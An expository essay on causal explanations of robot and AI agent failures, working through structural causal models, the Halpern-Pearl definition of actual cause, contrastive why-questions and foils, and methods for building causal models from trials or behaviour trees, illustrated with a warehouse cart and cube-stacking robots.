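# Causal explanations of robot and AI agent failures: what makes one good

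## Causal models and actual causes

A causal explanation of a machine's failure identifies the events or conditions that brought about one particular unwanted outcome. The outcome may be physical, as when a robot arm drops a cube or a delivery cart runs into a shelf, or entirely in software, as when an AI agent (a program that works through a task in many steps and chooses each action itself) deletes files it should have sorted. Engineers want these explanations to know what to repair, and courts want them after serious accidents. Much of the present method comes from philosophers and lawyers, who were arguing about what makes one event the cause of another long before there were robots.

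Computer science added a notation, the structural causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that specify how each one's value depends on others. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) traces such equations back to Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s and credits the computer scientist Judea Pearl with the framework that researchers now use.

### General claims and single events

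"High drops topple cubes" is a general causal claim, which anyone with a robot arm could test, while "The high drop toppled this cube" is about one event. Philosophers call the first kind of causation general (or type) causation and the second actual (or token) causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) illustrates the difference with "Drowsy driving causes crashes" and "The drought caused the famine".

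Explaining a failure requires a claim about what caused that particular event, because a general causal claim can be true without explaining it. Suppose that high drops topple cubes nine times in ten. One such cube may still have landed flat, then toppled a second later when a cable snagged it. An engineer who relied on the general claim would lower the drop height and leave the cable where it was.

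In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) argue that models of general causation are poorly suited to explaining one specific, possibly rare failure of a self-driving car or other computer-controlled machine. Researchers fit these models to many past runs in order to predict the next one. Good training makes the problem worse, they argue, because a well-trained controller fails less often and in less expected ways. General knowledge still supplies the equations, to which the explainer adds the facts of the case.

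### Variables, equations, contexts and interventions

Take a warehouse cart that has to halt when something blocks its path. It carries a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The cart stops if the camera or the lidar detects the obstacle and the brakes work. Four variables describe it, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- C: the camera detects the obstacle
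- L: the lidar detects the obstacle
- B: the brakes work
- S: the cart stops

The equation for S is

S = (C or L) and B.

There is an obstacle in the way throughout, so S = 0 means a collision.

The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language. It sets the left side to the value computed from the right, not the reverse. Repairing the brakes can make the cart stop, but stopping the cart by hand does not repair the brakes. Halpern and Hitchcock make the same point with a barometer. Low air pressure lowers the reading, but pushing the needle up does not raise the pressure.

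The values of C, L and B depend on factors such as dust on the lens, a black surface that absorbs the laser pulse, or a leak in the brake line. The modeller represents these factors as exogenous (outside) variables, which have no equations. A context is one setting of the exogenous variables, and it determines what happened in a particular case. As long as no variable depends on itself, directly or through other variables, the equations have exactly one solution in each context.

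An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value. Formally, the modeller replaces that variable's equation with the value and leaves every other equation unchanged. The notation for making the camera detect the obstacle is [C ← 1]. This intervention leaves the lidar and the brakes as they were, and only variables that depend on the camera can change. Applying it to the context of an actual failure gives a counterfactual, which describes what would have happened in that case had the camera worked.

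Halpern and Hitchcock argue that defining actual causes with a causal model is not circular, because the model's equations cover every possible intervention, regardless of what actually happened. The cart's equation holds even on days when nothing goes wrong, and nobody could tell from it alone whether a collision happened, let alone what caused it. Someone can also test the equations by taping over the lens and the lidar window, rolling a box into the aisle and watching what happens.

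### The but-for test, and two ways to defeat it

A but-for cause is a factor without which the outcome would not have occurred. David Hume expressed this idea in 1748, when he wrote of a cause and its effect that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". According to Halpern and Hitchcock, the but-for test is perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in the law of civil injuries.

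Now suppose the cart collides in two contexts. In Case A, both sensors miss the obstacle and the brakes work. In Case B, both sensors miss the obstacle and the brakes have also failed. The table shows what would have happened with each possible repair.

| What changes | Case A (brakes work) | Case B (brakes have failed) |
|---|---|---|
| The camera detects | Stops | Collides |
| The lidar detects | Stops | Collides |
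| The brakes work | Already true | Collides |
| Camera and lidar both detect | Stops | Collides |
| The camera detects and the brakes work | As for the camera alone | Stops |
| The lidar detects and the brakes work | As for the lidar alone | Stops |
| All three | As for both sensors | Stops |

In Case A, each sensor's miss is a but-for cause of the collision, since either sensor alone could have prevented it. The test works well here even though it gives two causes, because an event can have more than one.

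The cart in Case B has three faults, yet by the but-for test its collision has no cause. If the camera had detected the obstacle, the brakes would still have failed, and if the brakes had worked, no sensor would have triggered them. This is overdetermination, in which two or more factors are present and each is enough for the outcome. Here, the failure of both sensors to detect the obstacle was enough for the collision, and so was the brake failure.

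The but-for test also fails in cases of preemption, where one factor produces the outcome before another that would also have produced it can act. Suppose that a faulty scheduler sends two robot arms to push the same box off a table, and the first arm pushes it off before the second arrives. If the first arm had stayed put, the second would have pushed the box off a moment later, so the first arm's push fails the test even though it plainly knocked the box off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports near-universal agreement that the preempting event is a cause.

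### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause in 2001 to handle such cases, and revised it in 2005 after a counterexample. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then simplified it. The 2015 version runs as follows. Let M be a model, u a context and φ ("phi") the outcome. Let X be one variable or several, with actual values x. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if three conditions hold:

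- **AC1.** Both the cause and the outcome occurred: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
- **AC2.** There are a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and some alternative values x′ for X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- **AC3.** X is minimal: no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

The sign ⊨ means that the statement on its right is true in the model and context on its left, and ¬ means "not". AC2, the main condition, requires that changing the cause while holding some set W of other variables at their actual values would prevent the outcome. If W is empty, AC2 is just the but-for test. Halpern proves that every but-for cause involving a single variable is a cause under all three versions of the definition. AC3 excludes causes with unnecessary parts. Without it, he notes, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, then so does dropping the cigarette and sneezing.

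In **Case A**, the camera missed and the cart collided, so AC1 holds. Setting C to 1 while holding no other variable fixed stops the cart, so AC2 holds. AC3 holds because a single variable can't be reduced to a smaller set. The camera's miss is therefore an actual cause, and by the same steps so is the lidar's. The pair {camera, lidar} is not a cause, because changing either one alone stops the cart, so the pair fails AC3. The working brakes are not a cause, because breaking them would not have stopped the cart.

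**Case B.** No single variable satisfies AC2, and holding the others at their actual values does not help because those values are all faults. Setting both C and B to 1 stops the cart, so {camera, brakes} is an actual cause. {lidar, brakes} is another, for the same reason. {camera, lidar} fails AC2 because the brakes are still broken. All three faults together fail AC3 because they contain a smaller set that satisfies AC2.

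Halpern calls each member of such a set "part of a cause", and remarks that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts in this sense. Usage in robotics is looser. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) explicitly uses "causes" for parts of causes. A reader who sees "the brake failure was an actual cause" in such a paper should check which sense applies, because repairing the brakes alone might have prevented the collision if the term is used strictly, but might not have if it is used loosely.

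**The two arms.** Here the choice of variables starts to matter. Let A1 and A2 mean that the first and second arm set off, and let F mean that the box falls. With only these variables the equation is F = A1 or A2, the arms are interchangeable, and the definition yields the pair {A1, A2} as the cause. That misses the whole story, so the model needs variables for what happened at the table. Let P1 mean that the first arm pushes the box off, and P2 that the second does:

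- P1 = A1
- P2 = A2 and not P1
- F = P1 or P2

Both arms set off, but only the first pushed the box, so P2 = 0. To test the first arm, we set A1 to 0 and hold P2 at its actual value, 0. Neither arm then pushes the box, and it stays on the table, so AC2 holds and the first arm's setting off is an actual cause. To test the second arm, we set A2 to 0. The first arm still pushes the box off, whichever actual facts we hold fixed. The second arm's setting off cannot be part of a larger cause either, because any set of events that satisfies AC2 with it also does so without it. This follows Halpern's treatment of the standard example, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock arrives first.

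The 2015 version added the restriction to actual values. Earlier versions let the analyst set other variables to values they never had. Under those versions, the camera's miss in Case B counts as a cause by itself, because the camera would have mattered if the brakes had worked. Halpern grants that some people will prefer this answer. But the 2015 version distinguishes a forest fire that needed both lightning and a match from one that either could have started, which the older versions do not. It also avoids an error in the 2001 version. If one man loads a second man's gun, the second man never fires, and a third man shoots a prisoner dead, the 2001 version counts loading the unused gun as a cause of the death.

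Yaacov and colleagues give a shorter definition that omits the held variables. In their models of driving failures, the inputs are obstacles on a track, which don't affect one another, and there are no intermediate variables between the obstacles and the outcome. Holding an obstacle where it already is changes nothing, so the omission does no harm. But such a model cannot include P1 and P2. Yaacov and colleagues partly compensate by counting a crash at a different obstacle as a different outcome.

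Checking every combination of faults by hand quickly becomes infeasible. Three faults give seven combinations, and twenty give more than a million. Halpern shows that deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large model.

### How far to trust the definition

The 2015 version is in current use. For instance, *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts it because it avoids known problems with preemption and requires less computation. There is no consensus on a definition, however. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes a universal mathematical definition of actual causality as elusive and notes that some authors prefer several. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) replaces structural equations with a language of timed actions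 to handle quantities that change continuously, such as the temperature of a reactor core. Halpern himself says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the best anyone can do is show that it is useful.

There is a fairly good case that Halpern's definition of actual causation is useful for machines. Rosenberg and Glymour's review of his 2016 book, *Actual Causality*, concludes that the book contains no satisfactory theory. But they accept that when a machine of known design gives the wrong output, there is a fact about which components were at fault, and in the mechanical case they work through, the definition picks out the component to replace. They object to how the definition handles people. In their example, a gang leader orders his obedient gang to join him in shooting a man, and any one of the bullets would have been fatal. The definition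 counts only the leader as a cause, which they call morally intolerable.

### The objection from the choice of variables

A different objection does reach machines: the verdict depends on which variables the model contains. The cart shows how easily this happens. Add to Case B one variable, G, for "the brakes fail to answer a stop command". It equals 1 when a sensor detects the obstacle and the brakes are broken. The cart now stops if a sensor detects the obstacle and G is 0:

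- G = (C or L) and not B
- S = (C or L) and not G

S takes the same value as before for every setting of C, L and B, so no experiment on the sensors and brakes could distinguish the two models. In the actual collision, no sensor detected anything, no command went out, and G was 0. If G is held at 0 and C is set to 1, the cart stops. So the camera's miss is now an actual cause by itself, as is the lidar's. The brake failure is not part of any actual cause, because the double miss preempted it, just as the first arm preempted the second.

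The broken brakes count as part of a cause of the collision in the four-variable model but not in the five-variable model. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) finds the same effect when it applies the original Halpern-Pearl definition to a faulty doorbell. A fault that counts as a cause in one model no longer does in a logically equivalent model with one added derived variable.

The philosopher Ned Hall illustrated the objection with a simple example. B copies A and E copies D, and the two pairs are unconnected. Suppose A is replaced by a variable X that records whether A and D agree. X and D together determine A, so the new model computes B from X and D, which makes D a cause of B in that model. Hall called this result "plainly silly" and held that it is no less silly if causal claims are relative to a model.

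Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, replies that the same equations can fit two different stories, and that the silliness comes from reading one story into the other's model. In his story for Hall's second model, pollsters want to know the political preferences of Betty and Edward. David asks Edward. Nobody asks Betty, but Xavier asks a friend who knows only that Betty and Edward agree. The tabulator combines the two reports and records Betty as a Democrat, so David's report did help produce Betty's entry. Halpern's general advice is to add variables for the mechanism wherever more than one mechanism could have produced the outcome, as P1 and P2 did for the arms. In the 2015 paper, Halpern discusses adding a variable much like G to the forest fire example. He calls the changed verdict a feature, because including the variable signals that one cares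 how the fire came about.

The reply works for the cart, up to a point. An explanation of how this collision happened should include G, because the cart kept moving without a working camera and its brakes were never triggered. But for someone listing repairs that would have prevented the collision, it matters that fixing only the camera would have left the cart without working brakes. Both models are accurate, so the facts alone can't determine which one to use, as defenders of the reply acknowledge. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, call the choice of model ultimately subjective and dependent in part on the model's purpose. Halpern and Hitchcock hold that the world determines the equations once someone has chosen the variables, and that whoever chooses them must justify the choice, as a lawyer must when blaming an accident on faulty brakes.

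Halpern proves that the answer to "is this a cause?" can alternate between yes and no forever as variables are added to a model, even if each addition preserves every relation among the old ones. His remedy is to rank imagined situations by how normal they are and admit only those at least as normal as what actually happened. If the added variables depart from their equations only in abnormal situations, a single event that is not a cause will not become one, however many variables are added. He proved this for the 2005 definition, and he concedes that the assumption is strong.

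The remedy also creates a problem. The test that identified the first robot arm as a cause imagines the second arm setting off towards the box, with nothing in its way, and failing to push it, which is hardly normal. Rosenberg and Glymour make the same objection about Suzy and Billy. They argue that if only normal situations count, Suzy's throw is no longer a cause by itself, and the two throws become a joint cause again. Halpern answers that the imagined situation is not so abnormal after all, but Rosenberg and Glymour think he is assuming what he needs to show.

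## Stating the failure and the contrast

Halpern's definition tests whether something caused an outcome φ, but someone has to specify φ, and "the cart failed" is not specific enough. We could ask why the cart hit the box rather than stopping, or why it hit the box when the cart ahead stopped. Both questions are about the same collision, but they can have different true answers. Philosophers call the event to be explained the fact, and the alternative in a question of the form "why this rather than that?" the foil.

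Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, mostly on how people explain things to each other, and concluded that people ask why one event happened instead of another. People often leave that other event, the foil, unstated. An engineer and a warehouse manager who both ask "why did it fail?" may have different foils in mind, and may not notice until one of them gets an answer to the other's question.

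### What a why-question contains

The best-known account of such questions comes from van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*. His example is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" It could mean why Adam ate it rather than someone else, why he ate the apple rather than another fruit, or why he ate it rather than hand it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers the last question but not the one about other fruit. Van Fraassen therefore defines a why-question by three components, Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩:

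- P is the topic, the statement to be explained: the cart hit the box.
- X is the contrast class, a set of statements that contains P and its alternatives: the cart hit the box, the cart stopped.
- R is the relevance relation, which settles what sort of reason counts: a broken part, say, or a bad decision.

To show why R matters, van Fraassen uses an example of a fatal car crash from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. The physician attributes the death to haemorrhage, the barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defective brake block, and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the bend. Simply adding these answers together would miss that the planner imagines lower shrubs with the same bad brakes, while the carriage-builder imagines better brakes with the same shrubs.

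A why-question can also presuppose something false. In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, a reprint from the same book, van Fraassen derives three presuppositions of every why-question: P is true, nothing else in X is true, and at least one relevant reason is true. If the cart did brake, but too late, the reply to "why didn't it brake?" should correct the question instead of answering it.

Van Fraassen puts few limits on R, the relation that determines what sort of reason counts as relevant. Even a witch's spell may count, until someone evaluates the answer and rejects it. Machines suit a stricter R, under which a reason counts only if it reports part of an actual cause in a tested causal model. The questioner's interests can then select among the causes but can't add one.

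### The difference condition

A contrast class lists the alternatives but doesn't determine which cause to cite. Lipton's *Making a Difference* proposes that to explain why P happened rather than Q, we should cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the foil case. Suppose Smith has paresis, a late complication of untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. If only Smith had syphilis, that explains the contrast. If both men had it, Smith's syphilis still caused his paresis but doesn't explain why only he developed it. John Stuart Mill's method of difference, the logic behind controlled experiments, uses the same kind of comparison to discover a cause, whereas Lipton uses it to decide which cause explains.

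In Case A, the camera and the lidar both missed the obstacle, and the brakes worked. Suppose the obstacle was a black box, and the cart ahead had met it a minute earlier. That cart's lidar also missed the box, but its camera detected it and the cart stopped. The camera miss explains why the Case A cart collided when the cart ahead did not, because it helped cause the collision and only the Case A cart had it. The lidar miss was equally a but-for cause of the collision, but it doesn't explain the difference because both carts had one.

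If the foil is instead the same cart on the previous day, the answer becomes the lidar. Dust already covered the lens that day, but the box in the aisle was brown cardboard, which the lidar detected.

| Compared with | Camera | Lidar | Brakes | What explains the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cart ahead, which stopped | Detected | Missed | Worked | The camera's miss |
| This cart yesterday, which stopped | Missed | Detected | Worked | The lidar's miss |
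| This cart stopping today, which never happened | Open | Open | Worked | Either sensor's miss |

The philosopher David Lewis proposed a looser rule, that an explanation should cite a cause of the fact that would not have caused the foil, had the foil occurred. Lipton objects that this admits too much when the fact and the foil concern different people or things. Suppose the question is why this cart collided and the cart ahead did not. This cart's lidar miss could never have made the cart ahead collide, so it counts as an answer under Lewis's rule, even though both lidars missed.

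Lipton concedes that his rule is too simple as it stands. He has no general definition of a "corresponding" event. The rule works smoothly only when both cases are real, so it is harder to apply when a field deflects a particle from a straight path, because the undeflected particle is imaginary. Real cases also tend to differ in several ways at once. The cart ahead may have had newer software and half the load. With a causal model, an engineer can give the cart behind each of these values in turn and see which changes make it stop.

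### Choosing a foil

The obvious foil is success, but "it did not crash" is a poor description of success because it is also true of a cart with a flat battery. Lipton makes the point with a car that belches black smoke. A complete list of the smoke's causes would include many things the car needs in order to run, and removing one of them might just disable the engine. It is better to ask why the car smokes rather than runs normally. For the cart, the foil might be "stopped short of the box and then finished the delivery".

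When an agent fails by making a bad choice, another action makes a good foil. Suppose an AI agent deleted files it should have sorted. An ambiguous instruction to "clear the folder" might explain why it deleted them rather than moving them, while the lack of a rule requiring confirmation might explain why it deleted them rather than asking first.

Another run or another robot provides a foil that really happened. Lipton points out that such a foil holds fixed everything the two cases share, including things the questioner doesn't know about. Comparing the two carts holds fixed the aisle, the box and the lighting without anyone listing them. But the comparison can't reveal a fault that both carts have. An engineer who compared the cart only with the one ahead would clean one lens and leave the whole fleet unable to detect black boxes by lidar.

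The remaining option is the behaviour the designers intended, which requires a record of what they intended. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) argue in *Explaining in Time* that without an explicit plan or concept of what the robot was attempting, nobody can distinguish a mistaken action from a false belief or a physical fumble. A robot that drops a cup because its gripper slipped has failed differently from one that let go because it wrongly registered an order to do so, though video of the two drops might look identical.

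The most informative foil for repairing one machine is usually another machine of the same design that worked. When the goal is a redesign, the intended behaviour is a better foil because it can expose faults that every machine shares.

### Miller's two definitions

Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, translates the difference condition into structural causal models. He gives separate definitions for a foil that never happened and for a contrast between two real cases. In both definitions, the answer is a pair, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩, which gives the values of one or more variables in the failure, then their values in the contrast.

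A counterfactual question asks "why φ rather than ψ?", where ψ is a hypothetical alternative in the same situation. The pair answers it if five conditions hold:

- **CC1.** X = x is part of an actual cause of φ in (M, u).
- **CC2.** The foil ψ is false in (M, u).
- **CC3.** Under some intervention W ← w, X = y would be part of an actual cause of ψ.
- **CC4.** The two halves of the pair have no value in common. This is the difference condition.
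- **CC5.** X is as large as possible: no larger set of variables meets the other four conditions.

In Case A, let φ be the collision and ψ the cart's stopping. The camera's miss, C = 0, is an actual cause of the collision. Setting C ← 1 makes the cart stop, and C = 1 is then a cause of its stopping. The pair ⟨C = 0, C = 1⟩ therefore qualifies, and so does ⟨L = 0, L = 1⟩ for the lidar. A pair that combines the camera and lidar does not qualify, because in Case A they are separate causes rather than parts of a single cause.

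In Case B, the brakes had also failed. CC1 accepts parts of causes, so ⟨C = 0, C = 1⟩ qualifies again, even though a working camera would not have stopped a cart without brakes. The lidar and the brakes each supply a pair too. Miller proves that making all the changes that are consistent with one another produces the foil, but he does not prove that each change does so alone, so fixing what a single pair identifies may not be enough.

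A bi-factual question asks "why φ in this case but ψ in that one?", where both events happened. Miller calls ψ the surrogate, following the philosopher Petri Ylikoski. If the same model M covers both cases, with contexts u and u′, the conditions are:

- **BC1.** X = x is part of an actual cause of φ in (M, u).
- **BC2.** X = y is part of an actual cause of ψ in (M, u′).
- **BC3.** The two halves have no value in common.
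- **BC4.** X is as large as possible.

For the two carts, ⟨C = 0, C = 1⟩ is the only answer. Neither the lidar nor the brakes satisfy BC3, because the lidar has the value 0 in both cases and the brakes worked in both.

The two definitions require different things of the causal model. For a counterfactual question, the model must include the foil as a possible outcome, and its equations must be correct for a situation that nobody observed. For a bi-factual question, both outcomes were observed, so the investigator needs the facts of both cases and equations that hold in both, but doesn't have to search for a hypothetical situation that produces ψ.

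Sometimes the two cases follow different equations. Suppose a software update changes the cart's rule from "stop if either sensor detects something" to "stop only if both do". If the camera detects a box, the lidar misses it, and the brakes work, the old version stops and the new one hits it. Miller's general definition allows the two cases to have different models, and the answer then cites the changed equation. The definition also covers why an outcome stayed the same after a change, such as a repair that failed to stop the collisions.

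Miller distinguishes a contrastive cause from a contrastive explanation, which must also give the listener new information. He represents the listener's knowledge as the set of contexts they still consider possible. The values cited in the explanation must hold in some of those contexts but not in others. For example, a technician who already knows that the lens was dusty learns nothing from "the camera missed the box", although the miss is still a cause.

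### How finely to describe the failure

Van Fraassen holds that we explain an event only as an event of a certain kind. He writes that we can explain why a uranium atom decayed, but not why it decayed at that particular time. How we describe the event matters for machines too, because in the but-for test we check whether φ would have been false without the proposed cause, and that depends on how much φ includes.

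"The cart hit the box" is a better statement of the failure than "the cart crashed", which also covers other crashes. Suppose that a shelf further along the aisle had sagged into the cart's path, at a height that neither sensor covers. If the camera had detected the box, the cart would have stopped, waited for someone to clear the way, and then driven into the shelf. It would have crashed either way, so the camera's miss fails the but-for test for "the cart crashed", though it passes for "the cart hit the box". Halpern's definition can still count the miss as a cause of the crash, but only if the model has a separate variable for hitting the shelf.

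Stating the failure as the exact trajectory has the opposite fault. Let φ be "the cart's left corner struck the box at 1.32 metres per second at 14:03:07". If the cart had left the loading bay two seconds earlier, it would have struck the box at 14:03:05, and φ would have been false. The delay therefore counts as a but-for cause, as does anything else that shifted the cart by a centimetre. This problem is especially likely with AI agents, because two runs of the same task rarely produce identical text. If φ is the exact transcript, almost any change to the prompt would make φ false and so count as preventing the failure.

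A specific foil rules out most of these trivial causes. CC3 requires the changed value to help bring about the foil, while the but-for test only requires that the fact no longer occur. An earlier departure would have changed the time of the collision, but it would not have helped the cart stop.

Gijsbers (2011) shows in *Explanation and determination* that a question becomes harder to answer as the fact becomes more specific or the foil more general. For example, "Why did the cart hit the box rather than stop short of it?" is fairly easy to answer, but "Why did it hit the box at 1.32 metres per second rather than do anything else?" is almost impossible.

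A workable rule is to group outcomes that call for the same response. If any contact with a box requires a repair, the cart's speed can be left out. If the complaint is about a crushed load, φ should be "hit the box hard enough to crush the load", and the cart's speed and weight belong in the answer.

### Explanations without a foil, and bad foils

Not everyone accepts that explanations need foils. Temple (1988), in *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions*, argued that the contrastive and plain readings of a why-question should be equivalent. On his analysis, explaining "P rather than Q" means explaining "P and not Q". Lipton replies that a contrast can be easier to explain than the fact alone. Lipton's taste for contemporary plays explains why he went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out that evening. Likewise, a shorter route explains why the cart was in aisle 3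 rather than aisle 4, but not why it was making a delivery.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that someone can ask why a sample of copper burned green without wondering why it burned green rather than red. A defender of foils can answer that the contrast is with every other colour, or with the sample's not burning green. But "green rather than not green" looks like a foil invented to save the theory. Gijsbers (2017), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, grants that a question with no foil makes sense, and takes it as a request for everything that made a difference to the fact being explained. Nobody can supply all of that, so every actual answer is partial. He thinks the remaining dispute is about the word "explanation".

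Gijsbers discusses a man who falls past a third-floor window. Someone explains that a second earlier he was falling past the fifth floor. Together with the laws of motion, that fact is sufficient for the event, but it leaves the onlooker about as puzzled as before. "The agent deleted the files because its last step issued a delete command" is the same sort of explanation. A complete log does not solve the problem, because it contains material for answering many questions but no indication of which one to answer.

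The questioner may also choose a bad foil. Arnold and colleagues describe a robot that patrolled a boardwalk near Los Angeles and told people not to litter. When a fight broke out, a bystander pressed the robot's buttons to summon the police, but this did not call them, and the robot continued on its route. In the question "Why didn't it call the police?", the foil is a call the robot could not have made. Under Miller's definition, such a case has no contrastive cause, and he thinks the right response is to explain that the foil was infeasible. A designer may then ask a better question, such as why the robot had buttons that led a bystander to expect help.

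People can also choose foils that serve their own interests. The lidar's supplier would like to compare the cart with the one ahead, which identifies the camera as the cause. The camera's supplier would prefer to compare it with yesterday's run, which identifies the lidar. Both explanations are true, so anyone who reports only one should explain why that comparison is the right one. In a dispute, it is safer to report both.

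### Tests for a well-posed question

Before looking for causes, an investigator can put the question through these checks:

1. Did the fact happen as described? For a hypothetical foil, confirm that the foil did not happen. For two real cases, confirm both outcomes.
2. Does the foil describe a particular outcome that somebody wanted? If a machine with a flat battery would satisfy it, it is too vague.
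3. Could the foil have happened? If no setting of the model produces it, either the foil was infeasible or the model lacks a variable.
4. If the foil is another run or robot, what do the two cases share? The comparison cannot reveal a shared fault, so a serious one needs its own question.
5. Would a trivial change, such as a two-second delay, count as a different outcome? If so, the description is too fine. If it covers two crashes that need different repairs, it is too coarse.
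6. What sort of cause would count as an answer: a component, a decision, or a feature of the design?

The question "Why did the cart fail?" does not pass the first check. "Which sensor or brake fault explains why this cart hit the black box in aisle 3, when the cart ahead stopped for it?" passes all six checks, provided someone also asks why neither lidar detected the box.

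## Choosing the variables and building the model

The cart's equation came from knowing how the cart works, but most robots are harder to describe. Whether a dropped cube stays where it lands depends on friction, the gripper and how the cube bounces, and the robot's controller may be a neural network with billions of learned parameters. Anyone who wants to explain the failure still has to choose variables and find out how they depend on one another.

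An engineer can learn the equations from many trials, derive them from the robot's control program, or look for them by intervening inside a neural controller. The choice matters because the engineer can use the model to identify only those causes that it includes as variables.

| Source of the model | What it can name as a cause | What it can't name |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | Conditions that varied and that someone recorded, such as drop height | Anything unrecorded or constant, and decisions inside the software |
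| Control program | Checks, decisions and the inputs to them | Physical effects that nobody added by hand, such as a slipping grip |
| Inside of a neural controller | Parts of the network and the information they carry | Anything outside the network, such as a dirty lens |

### Learning the model from trials

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why did I fail?*, studied a robot that stacks one 5 cm cube on another. They chose six variables: the upper cube's offset from the centre of the lower one in each of two horizontal directions, the drop height, the colour of each cube, and whether the upper cube stayed on top. They then simulated 20,000 stackings in a game engine, randomly choosing the offsets (up to 3 cm either way), the drop height (0.4 to 10 cm) and the colours. Because the heights were random, nothing else could have influenced both the height and the outcome, so a reliable link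 between them had to be an effect of height.

From these trials they learned a Bayesian network, which consists of arrows between variables and, for each variable, a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. Unlike the cart's equation, which gives a definite outcome, the network gives only the probability of an outcome. They divided each offset into five intervals and the height into seven. An algorithm then placed the arrows using statistical tests. It drew arrows to success from both offsets and the height, but none from the colours. The algorithm could discard variables but could not add any that the researchers had left out.

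When a drop fails, the program looks up the intervals it belongs to. It tries every setting that is one interval away, then every setting two intervals away, and so on until it finds one with a predicted success above 0.8. The explanation is the difference between that setting and the failed one. The second of their cube examples went like this:

| Setting | Sideways offset | Drop height | Predicted success |
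|---|---|---|---|
| The failed drop | 1.5 cm (interval 0.6 to 1.8) | 5 cm (interval 4.5 to 5.9) | 0.58 |
| The setting the search returned | Same interval | 3.2 to 4.5 cm | 0.91 |
| Another setting that qualified | Within 0.6 cm of the centre | Same interval | Above 0.8 |

The robot explained that it had stacked the cube too high. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro point out that moving the cube one interval towards the centre would also have prevented the failure. The explanation depends on the order in which the search tries the variables. If a programmer had listed them in a different order, the robot would have explained the same failure as "too far to the side". An engineer who heard only about the height might never check the arm's sideways aim.

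The network in this example is also missing a variable. A predicted success of 0.58 means that most cubes dropped this way stay on, so something else must have distinguished this drop from the successful ones. The explanation therefore identifies a change that would have improved the odds, but it doesn't establish the counterfactual that this particular cube would have stayed on.

*WhatIf* (2026) looks more closely at the individual failure. Its method infers facts such as the object's mass and friction from the failed attempt, then simulates other actions with those facts held fixed. If another action would have done better, the method attributes the failure to the robot's choice. Otherwise, it treats the failure as unavoidable in that situation. On a retry, the method keeps the inferred mass and friction but assumes that any passing disturbance will be different. *Interventional Causal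 Circuits for Safe Robot Action Testing and Failure Recovery* (2026) also works on individual cases, using a learned model to diagnose a rejected plan and propose a targeted correction.

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro tested their network on two real robots, one with a two-fingered gripper and one with a suction gripper. Each made 180 drops, five at each of 36 combinations of offset and height. Agreement with the simulation was 71% for the first robot and 69% for the second. These figures compare predicted and observed success rates. The researchers gave examples of the explanations but did not measure how often the explanations were right.

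Learning from trials also needed some human knowledge. In a second task, the robot dropped a ball onto a plate or into a bowl or glass. After 800,000 simulated drops, the algorithm had found four links among the container's type, height, size and curvature but could not determine their causal direction, so the researchers set it by hand.

### Deriving the model from the control program

Many robots choose their actions with a behaviour tree, a branching program that runs checks and actions from left to right. A sequence node runs its branches in order until one fails, and a fallback node runs its branches until one succeeds. The warehouse cart could use a fallback node with two branches:

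- a sequence that checks whether either sensor has detected an obstacle, then brakes
- an action that drives on

If the check fails, the sequence fails too, and the cart drives on.

In *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) automatically turn a behaviour tree into a causal model. Every node gets one variable for whether it ran and another for its result, and an action node gets a third for the action it chose. The equations between these variables come from the tree. In a sequence, for instance, a node runs only if the one to its left succeeded. The engineer then specifies which facts about the world each node reads or changes, and how those facts affect one another. Since a fact can change while the tree runs, the model has a separate variable for its value at each stage. The actual values of the variables come from a log of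 the run.

Suppose someone asks why the cart in Case A, with two blind sensors and working brakes, did not brake. The program collects every variable that could have influenced the braking action, changes one at a time, and recomputes everything that depends on it. The cart would have braked if the check had succeeded, if the camera had detected the box, or if the lidar had, so the program reports all three. It tries pairs only if no single change works, then larger sets up to a limit. In the cube example, the search missed an explanation because of the order in which it ran. This program avoids that by returning every explanation of the smallest size.

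The questioner can then ask about the answer. If the check failed because the camera missed the box, they can ask why the camera missed it, and the program can trace the causes back into earlier runs of the tree.

Love and colleagues tested the method by changing one fact at the start of a simulated run, finding the first difference in behaviour, and using the program to generate explanations for it. In 1,800 comparisons on randomly generated trees, the change altered behaviour 706 times, and the explanations included the changed fact every time. They repeated the test on a simulated robot that plays a memory game with a person. The robot's tree had 33 nodes, and the causal model had 177. The changed fact appeared in all 196 sets of explanations.

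Despite the perfect score, finding the right explanation could still take a lot of sorting, because some sets contained as many as 38. The causal model of the memory game also used the same rules as the simulation that tested it. The test therefore shows that the search works when the model is right, but it could not have exposed a mistake in the model.

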